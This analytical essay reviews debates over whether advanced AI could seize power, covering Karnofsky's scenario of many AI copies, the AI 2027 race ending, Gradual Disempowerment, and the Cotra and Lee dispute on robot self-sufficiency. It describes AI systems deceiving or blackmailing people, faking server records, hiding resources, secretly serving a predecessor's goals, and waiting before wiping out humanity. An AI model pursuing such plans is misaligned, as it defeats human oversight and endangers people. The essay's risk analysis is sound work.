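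That last step is too strong. Companies and political campaigns test messages on small groups without controlling the country, and an AI could do the same. Hanania also considers an AI that has no master plan and outwits whoever is in its way at each stage. He replies that the stages get harder. Fooling a few engineers doesn't show that the AI can take over a state, and the longer it takes, the more time people have to respond or to build other AIs against it. This argument is better than the one about simulation because it applies whether or not the AI has a plan.

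Many of Hanania's readers said that he had chosen the wrong task for the AI, because it doesn't have to govern people if it can kill them, and killing takes much less understanding of society. One reader observed that a president can launch nuclear weapons and kill millions without any model of how those people interact. The same reader compared the AI to someone driving from Los Angeles to New York, who steers around the nearest cars without predicting the movements of every car on the way. Hanania gave up part of his case in response, writing that complexity theory no longer seemed a useful way to think about the problem.

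The readers are right that destroying a society takes less prediction than ruling one. An AI that wanted only to cause a catastrophe could ignore most of what makes politics hard. But an AI that wanted to survive the catastrophe and still needed human workers would have to govern them. The unpredictability objection is therefore strongest against this second kind of AI, and it weakens considerably once the AI can do without people.

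Other readers argued that speed would make up for a lack of foresight. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would experience each second as more than eleven days. Hanania replied by quoting the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that speeding up a search by a fixed factor helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. Pinker also agreed with Amodei that experiments would still limit the pace. This is a good answer for science but a weaker one for a negotiation or a computer attack, where the AI could reconsider its next move many times before its opponents had finished reading its previous one.

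### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the second essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, whose effects depend on how societies use them.

They divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its environment. An AI that can write a perfect plan for moving a billion dollars but has no access to a bank account has plenty of capability but no power over the money. A mediocre program that a bank has authorised to make payments has the power to move money without much capability.

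Human history supports the distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people owe their power to their tools rather than their biology. Barak and Edelman, who made much the same point earlier, estimate that the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution began, while human brains have stayed the same. They add that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more discoveries, not necessarily because he was cleverer.

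Since AI is a tool, Narayanan and Kapoor compare an AI working alone with people using AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expect people and organisations to keep most control, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

People can then limit an AI's power by limiting what it can access. Narayanan said in a podcast interview, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), that an AI's power depends partly on the environment it operates in, and that "environment is something that we control." A company can give a system only the permissions it needs for its task, have auditors test it before release and monitor what it does afterwards. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September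 2025 that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. For example, an AI could redesign itself to be much cleverer and still lack the authority to sign a contract.

This is a useful correction to stories in which intelligence leads straight to control, because it means anyone describing a takeover has to say where the AI gets its money, equipment and permissions. But the essay is limited to a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after that. They also think superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Their argument gives little reassurance to someone who thinks superintelligence is possible and wants to know what it could do.

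### Two replies

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* doesn't dispute that people could withhold power from AI, but argues that they won't. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that hospitals and courts were decades behind in adopting new prediction methods. The reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by a hospital, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. It also gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Grok was soon back in service, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

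These examples show that people adopt AI quickly and sometimes carelessly, but they are weaker evidence of how much power AI has. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer or stop using the chatbot. An AI that places orders, moves money or controls weapons without waiting for approval has much more power than even a widely used chatbot.

Many organisations would also have to withhold power at the same time. Suppose twenty of them each have a 95% chance of refusing to give an AI dangerous access. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty refuse is only about 36%. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, an organisation that gives in can hand over only the power it has, so a careless shipping company is less dangerous than a careless army.

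The reply also questions whether auditing and monitoring would work against a superintelligence. It compares them to precautions that protect people from ordinary criminals but not from a national intelligence service. Even spy agencies, which have good computer security, have to worry that their own employees might be working for the enemy. AI Futures Project accepts that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, because they give people time to find something better. The two sides therefore agree more about the next generation of systems than the essays' titles suggest.

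A critic writing in 2026 attacked the distinction itself. If "people using AI" is always one side of the comparison, then every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, so the claim that AI can't pull ahead is true by definition. Defining superintelligence as the ability to achieve almost anything has the same problem in reverse. We want to know whether the people in the partnership could overrule the AI if it turned against them, and neither definition addresses that.

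The same critic argued that intelligence is necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient. Powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they can hire physicists, and an AI could hire people and use other AIs. That is plausible, but an AI can't hire anybody without money or someone willing to act for it, so the question is again what people permit it to do. The critic noted that the Pentagon had asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes. This is better evidence than the example of the doctors, because it shows a very powerful organisation seeking fewer limits on an AI's use, though it doesn't show officials giving up the ability to switch the system off.

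### What time horizons measure

Experiments can partly test claims in both essays, and several relevant results appeared in 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates their time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time skilled people need for the task. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, finds out how long skilled people take to do them, and fits a curve relating each system's success to task length.

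By this measure GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, so nobody knows how far the best systems exceed 16 hours. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it did not consider the figures robust.

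Recent estimates have the horizon doubling about every four months. If that continued from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about seven doublings, in the middle of 2028. An AI with that horizon would be a remarkable engineer but not necessarily a remarkable strategist, because the horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how far ahead the AI can foresee events. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that can be scored on completion, so in Barak and Edelman's terms they are short-term however many hours they take. They also include no rival with equally good AI who is trying to make the plan fail.

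AI did less well in a test with less clear-cut goals. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies of AI agents attempting open-ended research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but they fit the essay's prediction that AI will be better at producing work to a specification than at deciding what is worth doing.

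### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubt that a very intelligent AI would be much better than people at manipulation. They remark that being much more intelligent than a dog doesn't help much in persuading it to give up a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, more specifically, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more telling because people had to give money, not just agree with an argument.

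This counts against Barak and Edelman's view that intelligence adds little to persuasion. It counts less clearly against Narayanan and Kapoor, because people who give to charity may be glad they did. Persuading a bank manager to commit fraud or an officer to disobey orders would be much harder.

But an AI seeking helpers might not need to convince any particular person. If only 1% of people would agree to some dangerous request, an AI that approached 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, though everyone who refused could report it. We can't tell from Hackenburg and colleagues' results how people would respond after a public warning, or with an AI of their own to check the claims they hear. We also can't tell whether an AI could keep a group of helpers loyal for months while its opponents tried to win them back.

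### Forecasting contests

Forecasting bears most directly on the unpredictability objection. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They think good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, which comes from chance and which skill cannot remove.

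AI Futures Project sees no reason why that limit should lie at the human level. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's predictions. Someone who had declared an upper limit before either advance would have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that they never thought the limit was fixed. Better polling, for example, makes elections easier to forecast, and new data and tools will help human forecasters too. They still maintain that forecasting differs from chess, where a machine wins by doing vastly more computation.

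The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest that measures how well people and AI predict events. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the AI systems' training data. By 2026 the best language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the superforecasters. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projects that the models will match the superforecasters in mid-2027.

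That result is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform the best trained people, and matching them wouldn't contradict this. If the models reach the superforecasters' level and stay there for several years while improving at other things, a limit near human performance will seem much more plausible. If they pass that level without stalling, the prediction will have failed.

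Even a clear victory for AI wouldn't settle Barak and Edelman's claim about long horizons. They could still be right if AI beat people easily on questions about next month but only barely on questions about the next five years. Comparing the AI's lead on ForecastBench questions with different deadlines could help test this. A forecaster in a contest also has an easier job than a strategist, because the events don't change in response to the forecast. An AI trying to take power would face people who watched its moves, used their own AI to predict the next ones, and changed their plans accordingly.

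## Karnofsky's argument from numbers and the AI 2027 scenario

Barak, Edelman and Hanania doubt that being cleverer than people would give an AI much power. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems that can do what a skilled remote worker can do, but no more. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who set out to destroy civilisation using only the internet.

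Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow them, and considers what would happen next. He doesn't discuss why the systems would want to do this.

### Counting the copies

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapts his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's report estimating how much computation such an AI would need, and he assumes the AI will arrive around 2036.

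- Training takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
- The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years.

The same computation could run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky says this is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The comparison arguably understates the copies' output, because a person works about 2,000 hours a year and a copy could work all 8,760. At that rate, the copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

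The result depends only on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run one copy, and neither is well known. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using hers would cut the population to about 32 million. He notes that also using her central figures for training would make the population larger than his. The number of copies running at once also depends on how long training took. The same machines could run about 630 million copies at once if training took six months, or about 160 million if it took two years.

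### From copies to power

Several hundred million AI copies couldn't take over from inside a data centre without money, helpers and equipment. Karnofsky expects them to earn money by trading or inventing things, and to spend it on computing power for more copies. They could recruit people through deception, blackmail or promises of better treatment once AI is in charge.

These helpers could buy or rent property in their own names and give the AIs what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, a site where the AIs can run servers and factories without anyone switching them off. The AIs could also take over a company's servers and fake the records to make the servers appear to be doing their normal work. A headquarters could grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs there would build robots and weapons, or take over other people's by hacking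 the computers that control them, until they were strong enough for AIs elsewhere to join them.

The AIs probably could not have a population that was both huge and secret, because copies need chips and electricity for as long as they run. The hardware figures that Kokotajlo and Lifland give in their notes to the AI 2027 scenario imply that one of Karnofsky's copies would use about 200 watts on chips of 2024 quality. All 317 million would use about 63 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixty large nuclear reactors. Better chips would reduce this, but even after a tenfold improvement the copies would need the output of about six reactors. A group of 10,000 copies would need only about two megawatts, which is much easier to hide, but 10,000 skilled workers are not a threat to civilisation merely because of their numbers.

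Karnofsky's main version of the story avoids this problem because companies run most of the copies openly. The copies are profitable, and they behave well until they have a good chance of winning. He also considers a world in which people deliberately create very few AIs. A single AI that escaped could then run many copies of itself on rented computers, with little competition for the computers. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous, but it depends on the AI acquiring a lot of hardware before anyone asks who is paying for it.

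The argument relies heavily on the AIs cooperating. Copies of one model would presumably have similar goals, so they might cooperate more easily than people do. They would still have to find out which other copies were in on the plan without alerting anyone, and a company could pose as a fellow conspirator to see which copies replied. If 300 million copies knew about the plan and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving it away, people would hear of it about 300 times a year. The AIs could limit the plan to a few copies, but then the rest wouldn't be preparing.

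Some critics expect the AIs of rival companies and governments to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people, which is true but only restates his assumption. He does expect warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. Revolutions usually divide a population, though, and almost everyone would have a reason to oppose this one, so a clear warning could unite people against the AIs. An ambiguous warning would be much less useful, particularly if the AIs were making their owners rich.

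### The AI that waits

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe an AI that gets past the physical bottleneck by waiting for people to build what it needs. Their scenario, which they published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. It has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it keeps racing a Chinese rival, with these results:

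| Date | Events in the race ending |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, whose real goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. |
| December 2027 | The most powerful politicians and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and many use it for hours a day. |
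| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is nearly free of human control. The United States and China, each urged on by its own AI, set up special economic zones, where regulations don't slow down the building of factories. |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month. |
| 2029 | The two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals. More zones open around the world. |
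| 2030 | Robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean, and in the middle of the year the AI wipes out humanity. |

Agent-5 could try to seize power in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. A delay of a few years matters very little to an AI that plans to spread through space, while a failed attempt could stop it permanently, since people still have nuclear weapons and more physical resources than it does.

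While Agent-5 waits, people do the physical work. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo and colleagues think their story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the officials it advises already want to beat China and already half believe that the AI is safe.

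But waiting is risky for the AI. Agent-4 is caught in 2027, and if two committee members had voted differently, OpenBrain would presumably have stopped using it. Suppose people have a 10% chance each year of discovering such a plan and stopping it. The AI then has about a 73% chance of lasting three years, but only about a 12% chance of lasting twenty. The real yearly chance of being stopped could fall as people come to trust the AI, as happens in the scenario, or rise as they get better at reading its thoughts.

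The speed of industrial growth therefore matters even to a patient AI. Timothy Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, expects 10 to 20 years between a robot prototype that can replace a person and 100 million or more affordable ones. If he is right, the AI has to keep its secret for much longer than it does in AI 2027.

### How fast the factories could multiply

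Today's world economy doubles about every twenty years. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the robot economy of 2028 would double in about one year if it had to rely on itself, and faster while it could buy from the human economy. In their scenario, growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold over a few years, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland support the one-year figure by comparing the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes. They estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. They get the factory's weight by comparing its floor area with the Empire State Building's. This shows that a factory can produce its own weight in goods within a year, but the plant assembles parts that other factories made from metal that other companies mined. To copy itself, a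 robot economy would also have to copy those factories and mines.

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes this objection to a similar forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote about robot factories covering the Nevada desert. Scaling up one advanced product requires scaling up all its components, which means changing the whole economy.

A better estimate would include those suppliers. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An economist can use them to add up the machinery needed at every stage from the mine to the finished robot. Assuming that robots supply the labour, the economist can then calculate how long all this machinery would take to produce a second set. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* does this with American data and finds that physical output would double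 roughly every year. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives about the same figure even with heavy regulation. Because both use the same method, their agreement is little extra evidence that the figure is right.

These estimates answer much of Nautilus's objection, because the tables include the components. The estimates cover how fast a complete automated economy could copy itself, but not how long it would take to build the first one.

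Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that the growth will accelerate, since manufacturers find cheaper methods as they make more robots. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose that the number of robots doubles every year at first, and that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the next three nine months, so the number of robots would become infinite within six years. That can't happen, so some limit must eventually slow the growth, and the estimate is useful only until then.

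One commenter on the essay thought energy would limit growth sooner than Forethought expected, at least for a factory that runs on solar panels. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy needed to make another, for example, the number of panels can't double faster than about every eight months, even if all their energy goes into making more. Annual doubling would still be possible, but the much faster growth that Kokotajlo and colleagues consider possible later would need better panels or another source of energy.

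Getting robot production started looks harder. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. In that case, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

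The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current production of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when funding is unlimited, and at least two years in most Western countries. Labour is less of a problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that building enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year would take only about 40,000 people, and running those factories would take 40,000 to 120,000.

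A million robots a month is 12 million a year, so AI 2027 reaches the upper part of Denain and Rivière's range two years early. But Denain and Rivière assume that people manage everything, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a million superintelligences direct the work and convert existing factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. They acknowledge that the fivefold figure is a guess, and the physical objection is largely a dispute about that figure.

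What counts as a robot also matters. The world already makes about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year, and most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Making a million robots a month would be extraordinary if they could repair a power station, but not if they were small machines like these. Even if they were all humanoids, and production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the zones would make only about 32 million more by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. To replace human workers by then, an AI would need faster growth, much more productive robots, or a lot of machinery that people had already automated.

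Nobody has enough evidence to be confident about any of this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against very rapid growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence wasn't warranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks and uncertainty about how governments would regulate AI.

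The scenario's dates have already slipped. Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 their single most likely year for AI of this kind, not their median. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen in mid-2029. The delay weakens the forecast but has little effect on the argument about waiting, which doesn't depend on when such AI arrives.

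### Losing control without an attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

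A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in keeping its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies come to supply nearly all its revenue, it can neglect its citizens without losing much revenue, much as some oil-rich governments do. If machines also do the work of the police and the army, citizens can't put pressure on the government by refusing to serve. Each company that replaces its staff with AI may be making a sensible decision, and a company that refuses may lose to its competitors.

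None of the four forms of the objection has much force against this. The AI doesn't need a secret factory, it can depend on people for decades, and it doesn't have to be much smarter than they are. People have plenty of time for countermeasures, but there may never be a day when countermeasures are obviously needed.

The link between doing useful work and having power is the weaker part of the argument. Pensioners do little paid work in most countries, yet they vote in large numbers and governments avoid upsetting them. Citizens who owned shares in the AI companies, or who kept a vote that still counted, might do well without jobs. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves, and that AI could come to influence elections and the news as well. People could lose power this way, but it would take a long chain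 of political failures, and they might end up comfortable and powerless instead of dead. That could still be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense.

### What people would have to hand over

Karnofsky, AI 2027 and *Gradual Disempowerment* don't show that an AI could overcome physical bottlenecks by itself. AI 2027 largely accepts that it couldn't, which is why Agent-5 waits. An AI that turned hostile while people still ran the mines, factories and power stations would face almost all the difficulties that critics describe. It might still kill a great many people if it didn't care about its own survival, but these three arguments do little to support that claim.

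They do provide an answer to a critic who thinks those difficulties will protect people permanently. If people choose to build an automated economy and let AI run it, those choices reduce the difficulties every year. The critic then has to argue that people won't go that far or will notice in time, which is a claim about politics and business more than about physics or the limits of intelligence.

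Forethought argues that competition makes restraint unstable. Suppose two rival countries start with equal industries, and one doubles its output every year while the other allows a doubling only every four years. After four years the first country produces eight times as much as the second, which would alarm the second country's military. But competition also gives governments a reason to keep control, since a government that hands its army to an AI it can't command has lost to the AI even if it beats its rival. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in competition, and both kept people in charge of launching them.

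The nuclear comparison is less reassuring for an AI that gives advice, because the AI, unlike a bomb, can influence decisions about its own use. The officials in AI 2027 keep the legal right to overrule Agent-5 but almost never use it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the AI gets its power from people who believe they still have it. One test would be for a government to run its factories, power grid and army without the AI for a week. A government that couldn't manage this could no longer switch the AI off safely, even if it still had the legal authority.

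## Cotra and Lee on whether AI could survive without people

AI currently depends on people much more than they depend on it. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would stop as their fuel ran out or their parts broke, and nobody would replace failed chips in data centres. An AI that killed everyone would soon shut down, so critics argue that an AI that wanted to survive wouldn't try to kill everyone.

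This objection holds only until machines can do the work that AI needs people for, which is why the AI in AI 2027 waits for a robot economy before it attacks. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how long it would take machines to reach that point, and their central estimates were at least forty years apart.

### What the machines would have to do

Cotra, who works at METR, defined self-sufficient AI in January 2026 as an alternative to "artificial general intelligence". She thought arguments about whether artificial general intelligence had arrived were unproductive because people meant different things by it. Her definition requires AI systems to have the machines and industry to keep copying themselves indefinitely without people.

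To stay switched on, the AIs would have to keep the power supply working and repair the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could begin by shrinking their own software so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they ran out of such improvements they would need more hardware, which with today's technology means the following work:

1. Mining very pure quartz, which comes from specialised mines.
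2. Turning the quartz into silicon wafers.
3. Etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light.
4. Putting up data centres to hold the chips.
5. Building new power stations to run them.

Somebody also has to make the lithography machines, the mining equipment and the robots, and the parts for all of them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, found it hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy.

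Keeping the electricity on would be more urgent than making new chips, because the AIs would stop running as soon as they lost power. If a tenth of the chips failed every year and nobody made new ones, about half would still work after six and a half years, so AIs that kept the electricity on would have several years to get a chip plant running.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power station but not meet the definition because people hadn't given it the robots to do so. She doesn't expect this gap to last. AI companies are already automating their own research, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor found much slower adoption in hospitals and courts, though chip makers have fewer regulators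 to satisfy than hospitals do.

### Forecasts forty years apart

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, told Asterisk that he puts the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

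Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if, within ten years, AI had the intelligence it needs to survive without people, but he expects it to lack the bodies. He has made versions of this argument since a 2014 essay for Vox, which Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises. He argued that machines need people for energy, materials and repairs, and that robots able to do all this would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them. He called this an infinite regress. Living things avoid it because they grow from cells, which copy themselves.

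The regress stops if robots can repair one another. Suppose every ten hours of robot work, including repair work, causes wear that takes one hour to fix. Then a tenth of the robots' time goes on repairs and the rest is free for mining and manufacturing. If ten hours of work caused more than ten hours of repairs, the robots would fall behind and eventually all break down. Whether the robots could keep themselves running therefore depends on how reliable they are, which Lee now emphasises.

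Lee also argues that an AI couldn't build its own industry against people's wishes. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI, he calls power over the physical world the weakest link in their case. He notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because governments controlled the resources needed to turn the scientists' ideas into results.

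Under an earlier essay in Understanding AI, Lee discussed Karnofsky's idea that AIs could build an army. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He expected that local officials would want to meet the chief executive before approving a large factory, and that the staff would work out what they were making. On an uninhabited island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

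This is a strong argument against a secret robot industry, but a weak one against the public industry that Cotra forecasts. She expects companies to automate mines, chip plants and power stations because it is profitable.

### Robot hands

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software. If she is right, better software could make robots people already own much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies, particularly their hands, are inadequate too. In that case, manufacturers will also have to design better machines before the race to produce them can begin.

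In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues in much more detail that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands skillfully. Brooks is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, so he has an interest in the outcome.

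Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Most factory robots still grip with two parallel fingers or suction cups. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

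Figure and Tesla, two American companies, planned to teach their robots from videos of people using their hands. Brooks thinks this leaves out the most important data, which is touch. Computers learned to recognise speech from huge numbers of recordings, but engineers had already spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. No one has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A group at MIT has made a start with a glove that controls a robot hand fixed alongside the wearer's own. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the forces on its joints.

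One of Brooks's readers pointed out that sceptics used to say much the same about language. They thought a computer couldn't learn to use words without experience of the things the words refer to, and they were wrong. The reader also noted that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and that nobody has nearly as much data on dexterity.

Brooks expects it to take more than ten years before anyone makes a profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity. He calls the idea that they will soon replace human workers one for one "pure fantasy thinking". But he is judging them against their makers' promise that they will do any manual job as well as a person, in workplaces designed for people. AIs running their own industry could redesign the workplaces. Lee accepts this, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if, for example, the machines they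 operated had bigger knobs.

AIs could also get by with slow robots. A robot that almost never stopped would work more than four times as many hours a year as a person, so it could take four times as long on each task, like the woman with numb fingers, and still get about as much done. When a reader suggested that slow robots might be good enough, Brooks replied that speed wasn't his point. He doesn't think current training methods will teach robots these tasks at all.

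Brooks also worries that two-legged robots could hurt people, but this matters less for self-sufficiency. These robots use a lot of energy in their legs to stay upright, and doubling a robot's height multiplies that energy by at least eight, so a full-sized robot can badly injure someone when it falls. Brooks advises people to keep three metres away. This danger will slow the spread of robots through homes and hospitals, but it wouldn't be a problem for an AI in a world without people.

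### Repairs and the last 1%

Lee worries at least as much about how long robots last. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. He imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

How long robots last can matter more than how many are made. If factories make 100 million robots a year and each lasts a week, only about two million are working at any moment. If each lasts ten years, the number working eventually reaches a billion. Going from one week to ten years has the same effect as doubling production nine times.

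Even durable robots might leave some work for people. Lee thinks a specialised machine is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and can do perhaps 99% of a job if a person is there to carry the parts over or fix the machine when it breaks. He is wary of the last 1% because of what happened with self-driving cars. Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations a decade ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step job without a mistake in only 37% of attempts, compared with 99% of attempts for a robot that gets each step right 99.99% of the time.

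Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate programs, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. They could do this because they trained on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern as robots train on a broader range of tasks.

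The economics favour Lee here. Companies don't profit from making factories able to keep running without humanity, and they stop automating when a person is cheaper than a machine. Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of repair costs and thin profits. An AI that managed factories and wanted to do without people could automate more than profit justified, but it would have to explain the spending to the owners if they were still checking.

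### What chip workers know

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so textbooks wouldn't replace it. If a tenth of the world's chips failed each year and the restart took thirty years, only about 4% would still be working at the end.

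Cotra answered that companies have a reason to train AI on what those workers do, because the chip maker TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects from AI companies. She also said future AIs may be able to learn the job by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee doubted that replacing workers would speed up the plants much, because he assumed the plants had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines. Neither he nor Cotra claimed to know the industry well.

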